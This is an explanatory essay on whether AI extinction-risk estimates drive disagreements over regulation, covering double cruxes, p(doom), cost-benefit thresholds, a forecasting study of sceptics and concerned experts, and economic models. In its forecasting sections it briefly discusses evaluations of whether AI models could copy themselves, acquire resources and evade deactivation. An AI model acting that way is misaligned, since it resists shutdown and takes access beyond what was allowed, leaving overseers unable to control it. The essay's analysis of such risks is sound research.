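# Is near-term extinction risk the crux of disagreements about AI regulation?

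## What a crux is and how a risk estimate bears on a regulation

Proposals for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) range from modest reporting requirements for the companies that build the most capable systems to an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Supporters of the strictest proposals often think there is a serious chance that AI will kill all humans, perhaps within a decade. Many opponents put that chance close to zero. People may therefore disagree about regulation because they disagree about extinction risk, the probability that AI causes the death of all humans within a stated period. If so, resolving the disagreement about extinction risk would also resolve the one about regulation.

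Extinction risk may be the crux of disagreements about some laws but not others. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still want a law because of fraud or cyberattacks, and someone who thinks it quite likely can oppose the same law as useless. Knowing what two people believe about the risk and the law is not enough to tell whether their views on the law depend on their views of the risk.

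### Cruxes and double cruxes

A belief is a crux for someone if changing it would change that person's conclusion. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, built a discussion technique around such beliefs and illustrated it with school uniforms. Two people disagree about statement A, that middle school pupils should wear uniforms. They look for another statement B, such as that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. B is a double crux if they also disagree about B, the person who believes A would give it up on learning that B was false, and the other would accept A on learning that B was true.

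Finding B doesn't settle whether schools should have uniforms, but the pair now agree on how to answer that question. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Duncan Sabien counts the exercise a success once both people accept that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not have them otherwise.

For AI, the test is to name a policy, change the belief about extinction risk, and see whether the conclusion about the policy changes. "AI should be regulated" is too vague to test, and CFAR advises people to define their terms, pick specific cases and argue about actions where they can. "Congress should make the developers of frontier models report serious incidents to a federal office" is specific enough (a frontier model is an AI model among the most capable at a given time). Each person then asks whether the reporting duty would be right if the extinction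 risk were, say, 0.1%, and again if it were 20%, whatever they really think the risk is. This is called conditioning on a risk level. If a person supports the duty at both levels, the risk estimate is not a crux for their view of it, however much they worry about extinction.

Sabien warns that someone may find that a supposed crux is false and still hold their conclusion, because they had other reasons they never stated. CFAR also allows for a person with eight supporting beliefs, any five of which would be enough to sustain the conclusion. No single belief is a crux for that person, so an opponent who refutes one at a time will seem to make no progress. The technique rests on informal theories and some encouraging experience, and Sabien says it has not been formally studied. That matters little here, because the definition of a crux can be sound even if the workshop exercise works no better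 than ordinary conversation.

In the uniform example, B is either true or false, whereas people assign extinction a probability. For a risk estimate, B therefore has to be something like "the risk is above 1%", with the threshold depending on the policy. Two people who put the risk at 20% and 90% agree on that statement despite the large gap between their estimates, while two people at 0.5% and 2% disagree on it.

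### What a p(doom) measures

People in these arguments usually cite their p(doom), an informal name for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe. Numbers can be clearer than words. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s and found that analysts who had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" took it to mean anything from 20% to 80%. But a number only prevents this confusion if people are estimating the probability of the same thing, and with p(doom) they often are not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, notes that there is no standard method for estimating p(doom) and that people include different outcomes in it.

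Risk estimates differ in the event they cover. Extinction is the narrowest. Existential catastrophe also includes a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers, and in some of those futures billions of people go on living. Even research papers mix up the two. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord for a one-in-six chance of human extinction by 2100, but Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe. The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), deliberately combined the outcomes. It asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so its answers can't be used to estimate the risk of extinction alone.

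A commenter on Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) made up a conversation that shows how exchanging p(doom) estimates can hide a disagreement. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humans will very probably lose control of their future. Bob thinks this is even more likely than she does, but he takes "doom" to mean everyone dying, so he answers 5% and adds that building AI is worth it. Alice concludes that Bob doubts humans will lose control, when he actually expects it and doesn't much mind. They disagree about how bad that outcome would be.

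The period varies just as much. King lists the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die soon after someone builds human-level AI or superintelligence, whenever that happens, each with its own argument. The short-term estimate depends heavily on whether present language models can lead to human-level AI at all. The estimate that assumes superintelligence depends instead on how hard such a system would be to control. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* described people who expect current models to fall short but expect their successors to be hard to control. Those people could honestly give a high figure for 2100 and a low one for 2030.

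A speaker's assumptions about future policy are harder to spot, and they are the most misleading in a debate about regulation. Suppose one person thinks the risk would be 10% if governments did nothing, but is confident that governments will pass strict rules and expects those rules to remove nine tenths of the danger. That person's p(doom) is 1%. Someone else thinks the risk is 1% and that no rule would change it. Both report the same number, but the first thinks strict rules are essential and the second thinks they are pointless.

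Small changes in wording can introduce such assumptions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) polled the audience of a debate at Harvard, using a question from Grace and colleagues with the word "unimpeded" added in parentheses. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the earlier survey. Most of that gap may well come from who chooses to attend an event on existential risk. The paper lists this self-selection as a possible explanation, along with the two years of AI progress between the surveys and the added word, which invites people to picture AI development without obstacles.

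Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the best-known people warning of extinction, dislikes p(doom) partly for this reason. In a thread reprinted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he wrote that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of doom if people take a particular action. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. One reader of the thread asked whether that meant a single country's policy or a treaty. Another pointed out that a policy usually lowers the probability without eliminating it, so the question needs a target, and 10% would call for very different measures than 1%. These objections seem right, so it may be better to keep the probability but pair it with an estimate of how much a given rule would change it.

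### The threshold calculation

Let p be the probability of extinction without the rule over some period, and L the loss if it happens. The expected loss without the rule is p × L. If the rule removes a share r of the risk, the expected loss with it is p × (1 − r) × L. The difference, p × r × L, is what the rule is worth as protection against extinction, and if C is the cost of the rule, then the rule is worth having when

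p × r × L > C.

Dividing by r × L gives the threshold probability, the level of risk above which the rule is worth its cost:

p* = C / (r × L).

A cheap rule has a low threshold, and so does a rule that removes much of the danger.

An illustration needs a figure for L. American agencies already put a price on small reductions in the chance of death when they decide, for instance, whether a safer road junction is worth building. The figure they use is the value of a statistical life: if each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets out the method, and the department's values under it are $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. The population was 341.8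 million in July 2025, as The Washington Times (2026) reported from census figures. With round numbers of 340 million people and $13 million each, L comes to about $4.4 quadrillion. (The newest figures would make it about $4.9 quadrillion, which changes nothing below by much.)

One hypothetical rule makes developers report on their models, costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk. Another bans the most advanced AI work, costs $10 trillion and removes half the risk.

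| | Reporting rule | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion (about $3 per American) | $10 trillion (about $29,000 per American) |
| Share of the risk removed | 1% | 50% |
| Threshold probability | about 0.002% | about 0.45% |
| Value if the risk is 0.1% | $44 billion | $2.2 trillion |
| Value if the risk is 20% | $8.8 trillion | $442 trillion |

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and a worried person who puts it at 20% differ by a factor of 200, but they should agree on the reporting rule, because its benefits are worth forty-four times its cost even on the sceptic's estimate. They should disagree about the ban. At 0.1%, the ban cuts each American's chance of being killed by AI by 1 in 2,000, which is worth $6,500 at the official rate, but it costs $29,000. At 20%, it is worth far more than it costs. For these two people, the risk estimate is therefore a double crux about the ban but not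 a crux about the reporting rule.

The example is simplified in several ways, only some of which favour the rules. People's willingness to pay for a tiny reduction in risk does not scale up indefinitely. At a 20% risk, the arithmetic makes the ban worth $1.3 million to every American, which most of them could not pay, and L as a whole is more than a hundred times what the American economy produces in a year. But L also understates the case for the rules by leaving out people outside the United States and people not yet born. It counts only extinction, so a permanent loss of control that left people alive would add nothing to the case for either rule. The calculation also treats the cost and effect of a rule as known, although r for an untried law is largely guesswork, and it compares each rule with doing nothing. If the reporting rule is available anyway, the ban should be judged by what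 it adds. That barely matters here, since the threshold for preferring the ban to the reporting rule is about 0.46%, but an intermediate rule that removed 40% of the risk for $100 billion would make the ban much harder to justify. Economists have built fuller models in which growth and consumption affect the threshold.

Still, even the rough version shows that concern about extinction doesn't require an unusual moral theory. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which counts people living now, already supports much more spending to prevent catastrophes.

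### When the estimate is not the crux

The reporting rule is the simplest case in which the decision doesn't depend on p, because the threshold lies below every estimate in dispute. Such a rule is a robust policy, one worth having under both low and high estimates of the risk. A threshold can also lie above every estimate. Suppose other countries ignore an American ban, so that it removes only half a percent of the risk instead of half. The cost is still $10 trillion, and the threshold rises from 0.45% to 45%. The worried person at 20% should now oppose the ban along with the sceptic. If they still disagree about the ban, they probably disagree about what foreign governments would do, and comparing estimates of extinction risk won't settle that.

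How often a threshold falls outside the disputed range depends on whose estimates count. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Almost no rule has a threshold outside a range that wide. But the very low and very high estimates may not be firm beliefs that anyone would act on. titotal quotes an experiment in which the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a sample of American college graduates how likely AI was to cause extinction before 2100. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million. Both of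 the rules above are worth having at 2%, and neither is at 1 in 30 million. If the way a question is asked can change the answer that much, the answer is unlikely to be anyone's crux, at least among people who have not thought about the subject before.

Even people who share an estimate may disagree about whether a rule lowers the risk. Someone may think that a strict national law would push development towards companies or countries that take less care. In the formula, r is then negative, so the rule does harm whenever p is above zero, and more harm the higher p is. Persuading this person that AI is more dangerous will therefore make them more opposed to the rule.

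A rule can also reduce the danger from AI while increasing another danger. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread observed that people who worry more about other threats to humanity, or who expect advanced AI to take a long time, might think the best policy is to do nothing or even to speed AI up, since AI could help against the other threats. Suppose a pause removes a tenth of the risk from AI but adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk from pandemics and war by delaying useful defences. If the AI risk is 1%, the pause removes 0.1 points and adds 0.2, so total risk rises. If the AI risk is 20%, the pause removes 2 points and is probably worthwhile. The two effects cancel at an AI risk of 2%. So the AI estimate may still be a crux for a person who opposes the pause because it "increases existential risk", and the only way to find out is to ask what they would think of the pause if their estimate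 were higher.

People can also disagree about L and C. Some hold that extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it also prevents all later generations. If the sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% multiplies L by 1,000 for this reason, the threshold for the ban falls from 0.45% to 0.00045%, and the sceptic ought to support it. Shulman and Thornley object that such arguments would require the present generation to accept extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk, and they conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on them. Whether or not they are right, two people who both estimate the risk at 0.1% could disagree about the ban solely because they value future people differently.

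A higher estimate of the ban's cost raises the threshold. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure major diseases and multiply incomes will say that a ban costs far more than $10 trillion. At $1 quadrillion the threshold is 45%, so a person who puts the risk at 20% can oppose the ban without inconsistency. The benefits of AI are about as uncertain as the dangers, yet people ask each other to estimate them much less often.

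Finally, a person may want the rule because it prevents other harms, such as fraud or attacks on hospitals. If H is the value of preventing those harms, the rule is worth having when p × r × L + H > C, and the threshold for p becomes (C − H) / (r × L). If the reporting rule costs $1 billion and prevents $1.5 billion of ordinary damage, the threshold is below zero, so the rule would be worth having even if AI could never kill everyone. A person who reasons this way is like the one in CFAR's example, who has more support for their position than they need. They may talk about extinction constantly and sincerely, and still favor the rule if someone convinced them that AI posed no such risk. Similarly, an opponent may object that a law gives officials too much power over what people may write or compute. This adds a cost to C, which may be too large for any p they could be persuaded to accept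 to justify the law.

### Why "near-term" matters

So far p has been a single number for a single period. When the danger would arrive also matters, because a legislature that does not act this year can act later. "Near-term" here means within about ten years unless a source sets another period.

Two people could both put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 20% and both think the ban would halve it, but disagree about when the danger will come. One expects almost all of it in the next ten years. The other expects 0.1% in the next ten years and the remaining 19.9% afterwards. If the $10 trillion is the cost of ten years of the ban, the comparison for the first person is roughly as before, and the ban's benefits far exceed its cost. For the second, banning now gives protection worth $2.2 trillion against a 0.1% danger and leaves the larger danger for a later law. Waiting saves money and allows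 time to learn more. In ten years, the danger may look much smaller, in which case the country has avoided an expensive mistake, or researchers may have found a cheaper rule that works as well. The two people therefore disagree about whether to pass the ban, even though they have the same p(doom) by 2100, the same values and the same opinion of the policy.

There is some evidence that real disagreements about AI risk are partly about timing. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, described a project with 22 people who held strongly opposed views. The concerned group put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population together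 with a large fall in wellbeing, the groups said 40% and 30%. The second question changed both the event and the period, so the narrower gap can't be attributed to timing alone. Karger nonetheless took it as a sign that much of the disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that both groups might then want many of the same precautions. That seems fair for research and cheap preparation, but it doesn't follow for expensive rules, because a sceptic who expects the danger in 300 years has a good reason to leave those rules to people who will know more.

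The weak point in the case for waiting is its assumption that a later law will work as well as an earlier one. By then the necessary chips and software may be everywhere, companies may be too powerful to restrain, or the danger may arrive with too little warning for a legislature to respond. In the example, the person who expects the danger late loses $7.8 trillion on balance by banning now. But 19.9% of L is about $880 trillion, so if ten years of delay would lower the share of risk that a ban can remove from 50% to 49%, the delay costs $8.8 trillion and banning now comes out ahead. When the total risk is as high as 20%, a very small loss of control over the later outcome is enough to cancel the savings from waiting, unless what the country learns in the meantime is worth more. At a total risk of 0.2%, half of it after the first decade, the ban would have to lose more than its entire 50%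 effectiveness before waiting became the worse choice. Whether a good law will still be possible in ten years depends on politics and the spread of technology, so two people can disagree about it even if they agree on every probability of extinction.

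## The forecasting study that looked for cruxes between sceptics and the concerned

Karger's two groups, one putting the risk at 25% and the other at 0.1%, took part in a study of why such estimates stay so far apart. The study looked for evidence that would arrive by 2030 and bring the estimates closer together, but found very little.

### The 2022 tournament

The study followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 people forecast the dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in these subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Neither group persuaded the other much. The median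 AI expert still put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Some critics thought the discussion was too shallow. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that two months, split with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, a longer discussion with better-informed people should produce more agreement.

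### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this with 22 people in April and May 2023 and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The 11 sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and stood out for the quality of their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%, and chose AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Candidates were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, and by people in the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Because the organisers picked the two groups for their disagreement, the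 size of the gap between them doesn't show how common either view is.

Participants read, wrote forecasts and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics had extra reading and question sessions with AI risk experts, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

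The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined narrowly as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Karger's 25% and 0.1% are answers to this question, so they cover collapse as well as extinction. They exclude a future in which AI takes permanent control and billions of people live on under it. One concerned participant cut their estimate from 65% to 55% partly because they had come to think such a takeover more likely, so the lower estimate doesn't show that they had become more optimistic.

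| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments don't seem to have been the main reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six pointed to how regulators and the public were starting to react. One of the three moved from 21% to 18% after deciding that the European Union and the United States would probably adopt regulation that reduced the danger, so the 18% already includes the expected effect of regulation.

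The participants mostly understood each other. At the end, each summarised the best arguments on both sides, and these summaries usually matched what the other group had written for itself. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the shallow-discussion theory in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's Effective Altruism Forum post about the study noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position omitted the concerned group's first argument, that human survival requires many things to go right.

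This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside debates about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents on other topics whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to count either way.

### How to measure a crux

In the study, cruxes are events that would change someone's estimate of the risk. The study left open what that person would then conclude about policy.

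The organisers and participants collected about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. They spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four more. For each question, participants gave the probability of an event, C, and the probability of a catastrophe, U, if C happened. These two numbers and the participant's current estimate of the probability of U determine the probability of U if C does not happen.

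Value of information measures how much someone expects the answer to change their own estimate. It uses a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a new estimate a and an old estimate b, with logarithms to base 10, this is

KL(a ‖ b) = a × log(a / b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) / (1 − b)).

The distance is zero if the estimate stays the same, and it grows as the two move apart. Writing P(U|C) for the probability of a catastrophe if C happens, the value of information is the average distance over the two possible answers:

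VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C) ‖ P(U)).

In one of the study's examples, a person puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Their estimate would rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% otherwise. The distances from the original estimate to these two are 0.0080 and 0.0027, and weighting them by 35% and 65% gives about 0.0045. The study compares this with the value of a perfect question, one that reveals whether the catastrophe happens. For this person that value is 0.217, so the real question provides about 2% of the possible information, which is a good result by the study's standards.

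Value of discrimination concerns two people and measures how much closer the answer should bring them. Their disagreement is the distance between their estimates, taken in both directions:

D = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a).

The measure is then

VOD = D now − [q × D if C happens + (1 − q) × D if it does not],

where q is a compromise between their two probabilities for C, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive value means that they should end up closer, and a negative value means that they should end up further apart.

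Suppose one person is 99% sure that human-level AI will arrive and puts the risk of doom at 60% whether or not it does. Another puts the chance of human-level AI at 1% and the risk of doom at 1%, which would become 60% if human-level AI arrived and 0.4% if it did not. D is 1.28 today, and would be zero if human-level AI arrived and about 1.53 if it did not. The odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 average to even odds, so q is 50% and the expected disagreement is about 0.77. Learning whether human-level AI will arrive would remove roughly two fifths of the disagreement in expectation.

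The question works so well because the two people disagree about whether human-level AI is coming. If they gave C the same probability, VOD could never be positive. A consistent forecaster's estimate, averaged over the possible answers, equals their current estimate, so two people who agree about the odds can't expect the answer to narrow the gap between them. CFAR's definition of a double crux also requires the two people to disagree about B. One sceptic discovered by accident that their own forecast was inconsistent. They remarked on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards, then realised that it must already be too low and raised it tenfold.

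### The best question they found

The strongest crux was a question about dangerous capabilities. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether leading AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models in the wild could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other, counting a quick and a longer version of it together.

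For the typical pair, even this question would not do much. The study gives the two people the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | about 19 points |

Blake thought a positive finding was 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which makes q about 22%. Their disagreement is expected to shrink by 5.35% on the study's logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the expected gap shrinks from 22.7 to about 21.7. A positive finding would widen the gap in percentage points, because it would alarm Yael and hardly affect Blake. The gap narrows only if there is no positive finding and Yael becomes slightly less concerned.

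It is easy to read too much into the 5% figure. It applies to one question at a time, and the study did not ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together. It is also an average, and sceptics can't consistently expect large changes on average. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would contradict themselves if they saw more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. They might still change their mind completely if the unlikely event occurred. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% on a positive finding, but this tenfold increase adds little to the average because they thought the finding so improbable.

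Apart from the dangerous-capability question, the groups tended to care about different evidence. The concerned group's most informative question by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their own risk estimates. If so, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%. The median sceptic wouldn't change theirs, so this question was likely to widen the disagreement. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would come to put the risk at 5% or more. So each group gave weight to whether people like themselves would change their minds. That need not be tribal, since a change of mind among people whose reasoning one trusts is a sign that they have seen good evidence. But evidence that convinces one side's experts may not persuade the other side.

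### Why the estimates stay apart

Both groups thought AI would probably become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

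On the sceptics' view, that leaves a long period in which AI can do nearly all mental work and humans remain in charge. They expected some important tasks to keep needing people, and robots to lag behind software. They also put a 20% chance on powerful AI being built but not widely deployed, because of its cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Many of them thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, but this can't explain most of the gap between the groups. When the study asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was still 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the concerned group.

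Much of the remaining disagreement stems from differences in how people reason about events without precedent. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described two styles. People using the first assume that extinction requires a series of things to go wrong, and multiplying the probabilities makes extinction unlikely. People using the second assume that survival requires a series of things to go right, which makes survival unlikely. With five independent steps at 50% each, the first style gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. The answer depends entirely on which outcome a person treats as the default. Sceptics started from a world that usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

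Rosenberg and colleagues describe the concerned group as more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that this might follow from the position itself, because nothing like human-level AI has ever existed, so sceptics can point to history while anyone predicting a break with it has to supply a theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them, and that it is a bad sign when such an argument fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. This is a reasonable point, though that record is mostly about short-term geopolitics. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days, and there isn't much evidence that anyone can forecast 77 years ahead.

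The groups also disagreed about how society would respond. Sceptics expected people to notice dangers as they appeared and act, and one complained that AI experts underestimated the coming guardrails. Concerned participants thought competition would push companies and governments to take risks. So some sceptics were also assuming future safeguards when they gave low estimates.

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked whether AI would cause at least one of a broader set of outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical wellbeing to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

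| When a severe outcome first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The figures are medians of separate answers, so the columns need not add up.) The table helps to separate the effects of the kind of harm and the date, which Karger's comparison combined. When the question covers a broader range of harms before 2100, the sceptics' estimate rises from about 0.1% to 7.6%, and the ratio of the concerned group's estimate to theirs falls from 250 to less than five. The gap in percentage points hardly changes. It shrinks only when the period is extended, and is 10 points over the full thousand years. Timing therefore accounts for a good deal of the disagreement, but the median sceptic also thinks AI is far more likely to do serious damage this century than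 to cause an existential catastrophe.

### What has happened since

In 2025, the institute checked the first 38 tournament questions with known answers and found that AI had progressed faster than either group expected (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*). AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

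Most of the sceptics in the 2023 study were superforecasters from this tournament, so the result is some evidence against their slower timelines. It is much weaker evidence that the concerned group is right about 2100. Over all 38 questions, the two kinds of forecaster were about equally accurate, and both had been too optimistic about climate technology. Individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their view of long-run risk.

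A surprising result can also leave the disagreement unchanged. In the 2023 study, participants forecast whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the open problems on David Hilbert's list, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median probability was 20% among sceptics and 10% among the concerned. Participants said such a result would leave their median estimates of the risk at 0.12% for sceptics and 20% for the concerned, the same as the groups' final estimates in 2023.

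The dangerous-capability question runs until the end of 2030. A positive finding could come at any time, but the concerned group would have to wait the remaining four years to be reassured by a negative one. The question's wording may be a bigger problem than the wait. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post asked what "evading deactivation" meant. It might mean only that copies of a system restart one another when someone shuts one down, or that a system can break into secure private computing clusters and run there, which is far harder. The resolution rules leave the standard to the evaluators, who could answer "yes" on the basis of the weaker version, although the stronger one is more likely to move sceptics. One sceptic had already said that a positive finding might reflect only a weak form of the three abilities, and that it would probably lead people to strengthen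 safeguards.

### Risk estimates and policy views

Participants in the study were not asked which laws they would support, either at their own risk estimate or at a different one. The study therefore can't show whether the gap between 0.12% and 20% is a crux for anyone's view of regulation.

Several of the study's questions did mention regulation, but they were about whether it would happen. One was whether the US government would adopt at least five of 12 policy ideas from Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy by the end of 2030. The median estimate among the concerned was 18% if it did and 28% if it didn't. The difference isn't necessarily the effect of the policies, so it may not supply the r in the threshold formula. Most participants seem to have imagined the whole world in which the policies had passed, and governments might pass them because AI had become frightening or because governments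 had become more competent in general. The same ambiguity affects the finding that a US law requiring tests before deployment would not change the median estimate in either group. Such a law could reduce the danger, but its passage could also be evidence that the danger was greater than expected, and the two effects could cancel out.

Participants were also not very good at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the study because policymakers had begun to pay attention. The concerned group also estimated the risk if two AI disasters of increasing size were to happen. Their median estimate was 37% when they had ten minutes to think and 17% when they had an hour. Some answers to questions like "what would you support if the risk were 20%?" are likely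 to be just as unstable.

A few sceptics volunteered opinions about policy anyway. One called 1% "a high risk". Another saw no reason for the policy response to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. For that person, where the risk falls between 1% and 25% is not a crux, at least for whatever policies they had in mind. These remarks come from only two people, and neither named a law.

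Combining the study's numbers with the threshold calculation gives a different picture from the 5% headline. The hypothetical ban that costs $10 trillion and halves the risk is worth having if the risk is above about 0.45%. The median concerned participant's estimate is far above that whatever METR finds. The median sceptic's estimate starts at 0.1% and would rise to 1% on a positive finding. Such a finding could therefore lead both to support the ban, even though their risk estimates would still differ by more than 20 percentage points. Value of discrimination gives almost no weight to this possibility, because sceptics think the finding so unlikely and because it measures the distance between two estimates, regardless of whether either crosses a threshold. Someone looking for agreement on policy would do better to look for events that would raise the sceptic's estimate above the threshold,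 and could then propose a rule that takes effect only if one of them occurs.

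## Economic models of how much risk justifies how much restriction

The hypothetical ban in the threshold calculation cost $10 trillion, a round number chosen for illustration. In practice, most of the loss from banning advanced AI would be in economic growth and medical progress. Researchers have built models that value those benefits and calculate how much extinction risk is worth accepting to get them. The acceptable risk ranges from below 1% to nearly 100%, and most of that variation comes from assumptions unrelated to how dangerous AI is.

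### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g but carries a probability δ of killing everyone for each year it runs. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year and whose year of life is worth about $250,000 on official figures. If the AI brings growth of 10% a year, it shouldn't run at all when the annual risk is above 10% / 6, or about 1.7%.

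At a lower risk, the AI should run for a while and then stop, because v rises as people get richer. They have more to lose by dying and less to gain from more income. How fast v rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

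Suppose the annual risk is 1%. The AI should then run until v reaches 10% / 1% = 10.

- If γ is 1, v rises with the logarithm of consumption. Going from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 33%.
- If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 1.57, which takes only 4.5 years. The chance of extinction is 4%.

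At an annual risk of 2%, the AI should never run in either case. Raising the risk from 1% to 2% can therefore change the answer from 40 years of AI to none, which makes the risk estimate a crux. But two people who agree on 1% can still disagree about whether to stop after 4.5 years or 40 if they differ on how much becoming very rich matters. Jones says the two risk figures are made up, so neither result is a recommendation.

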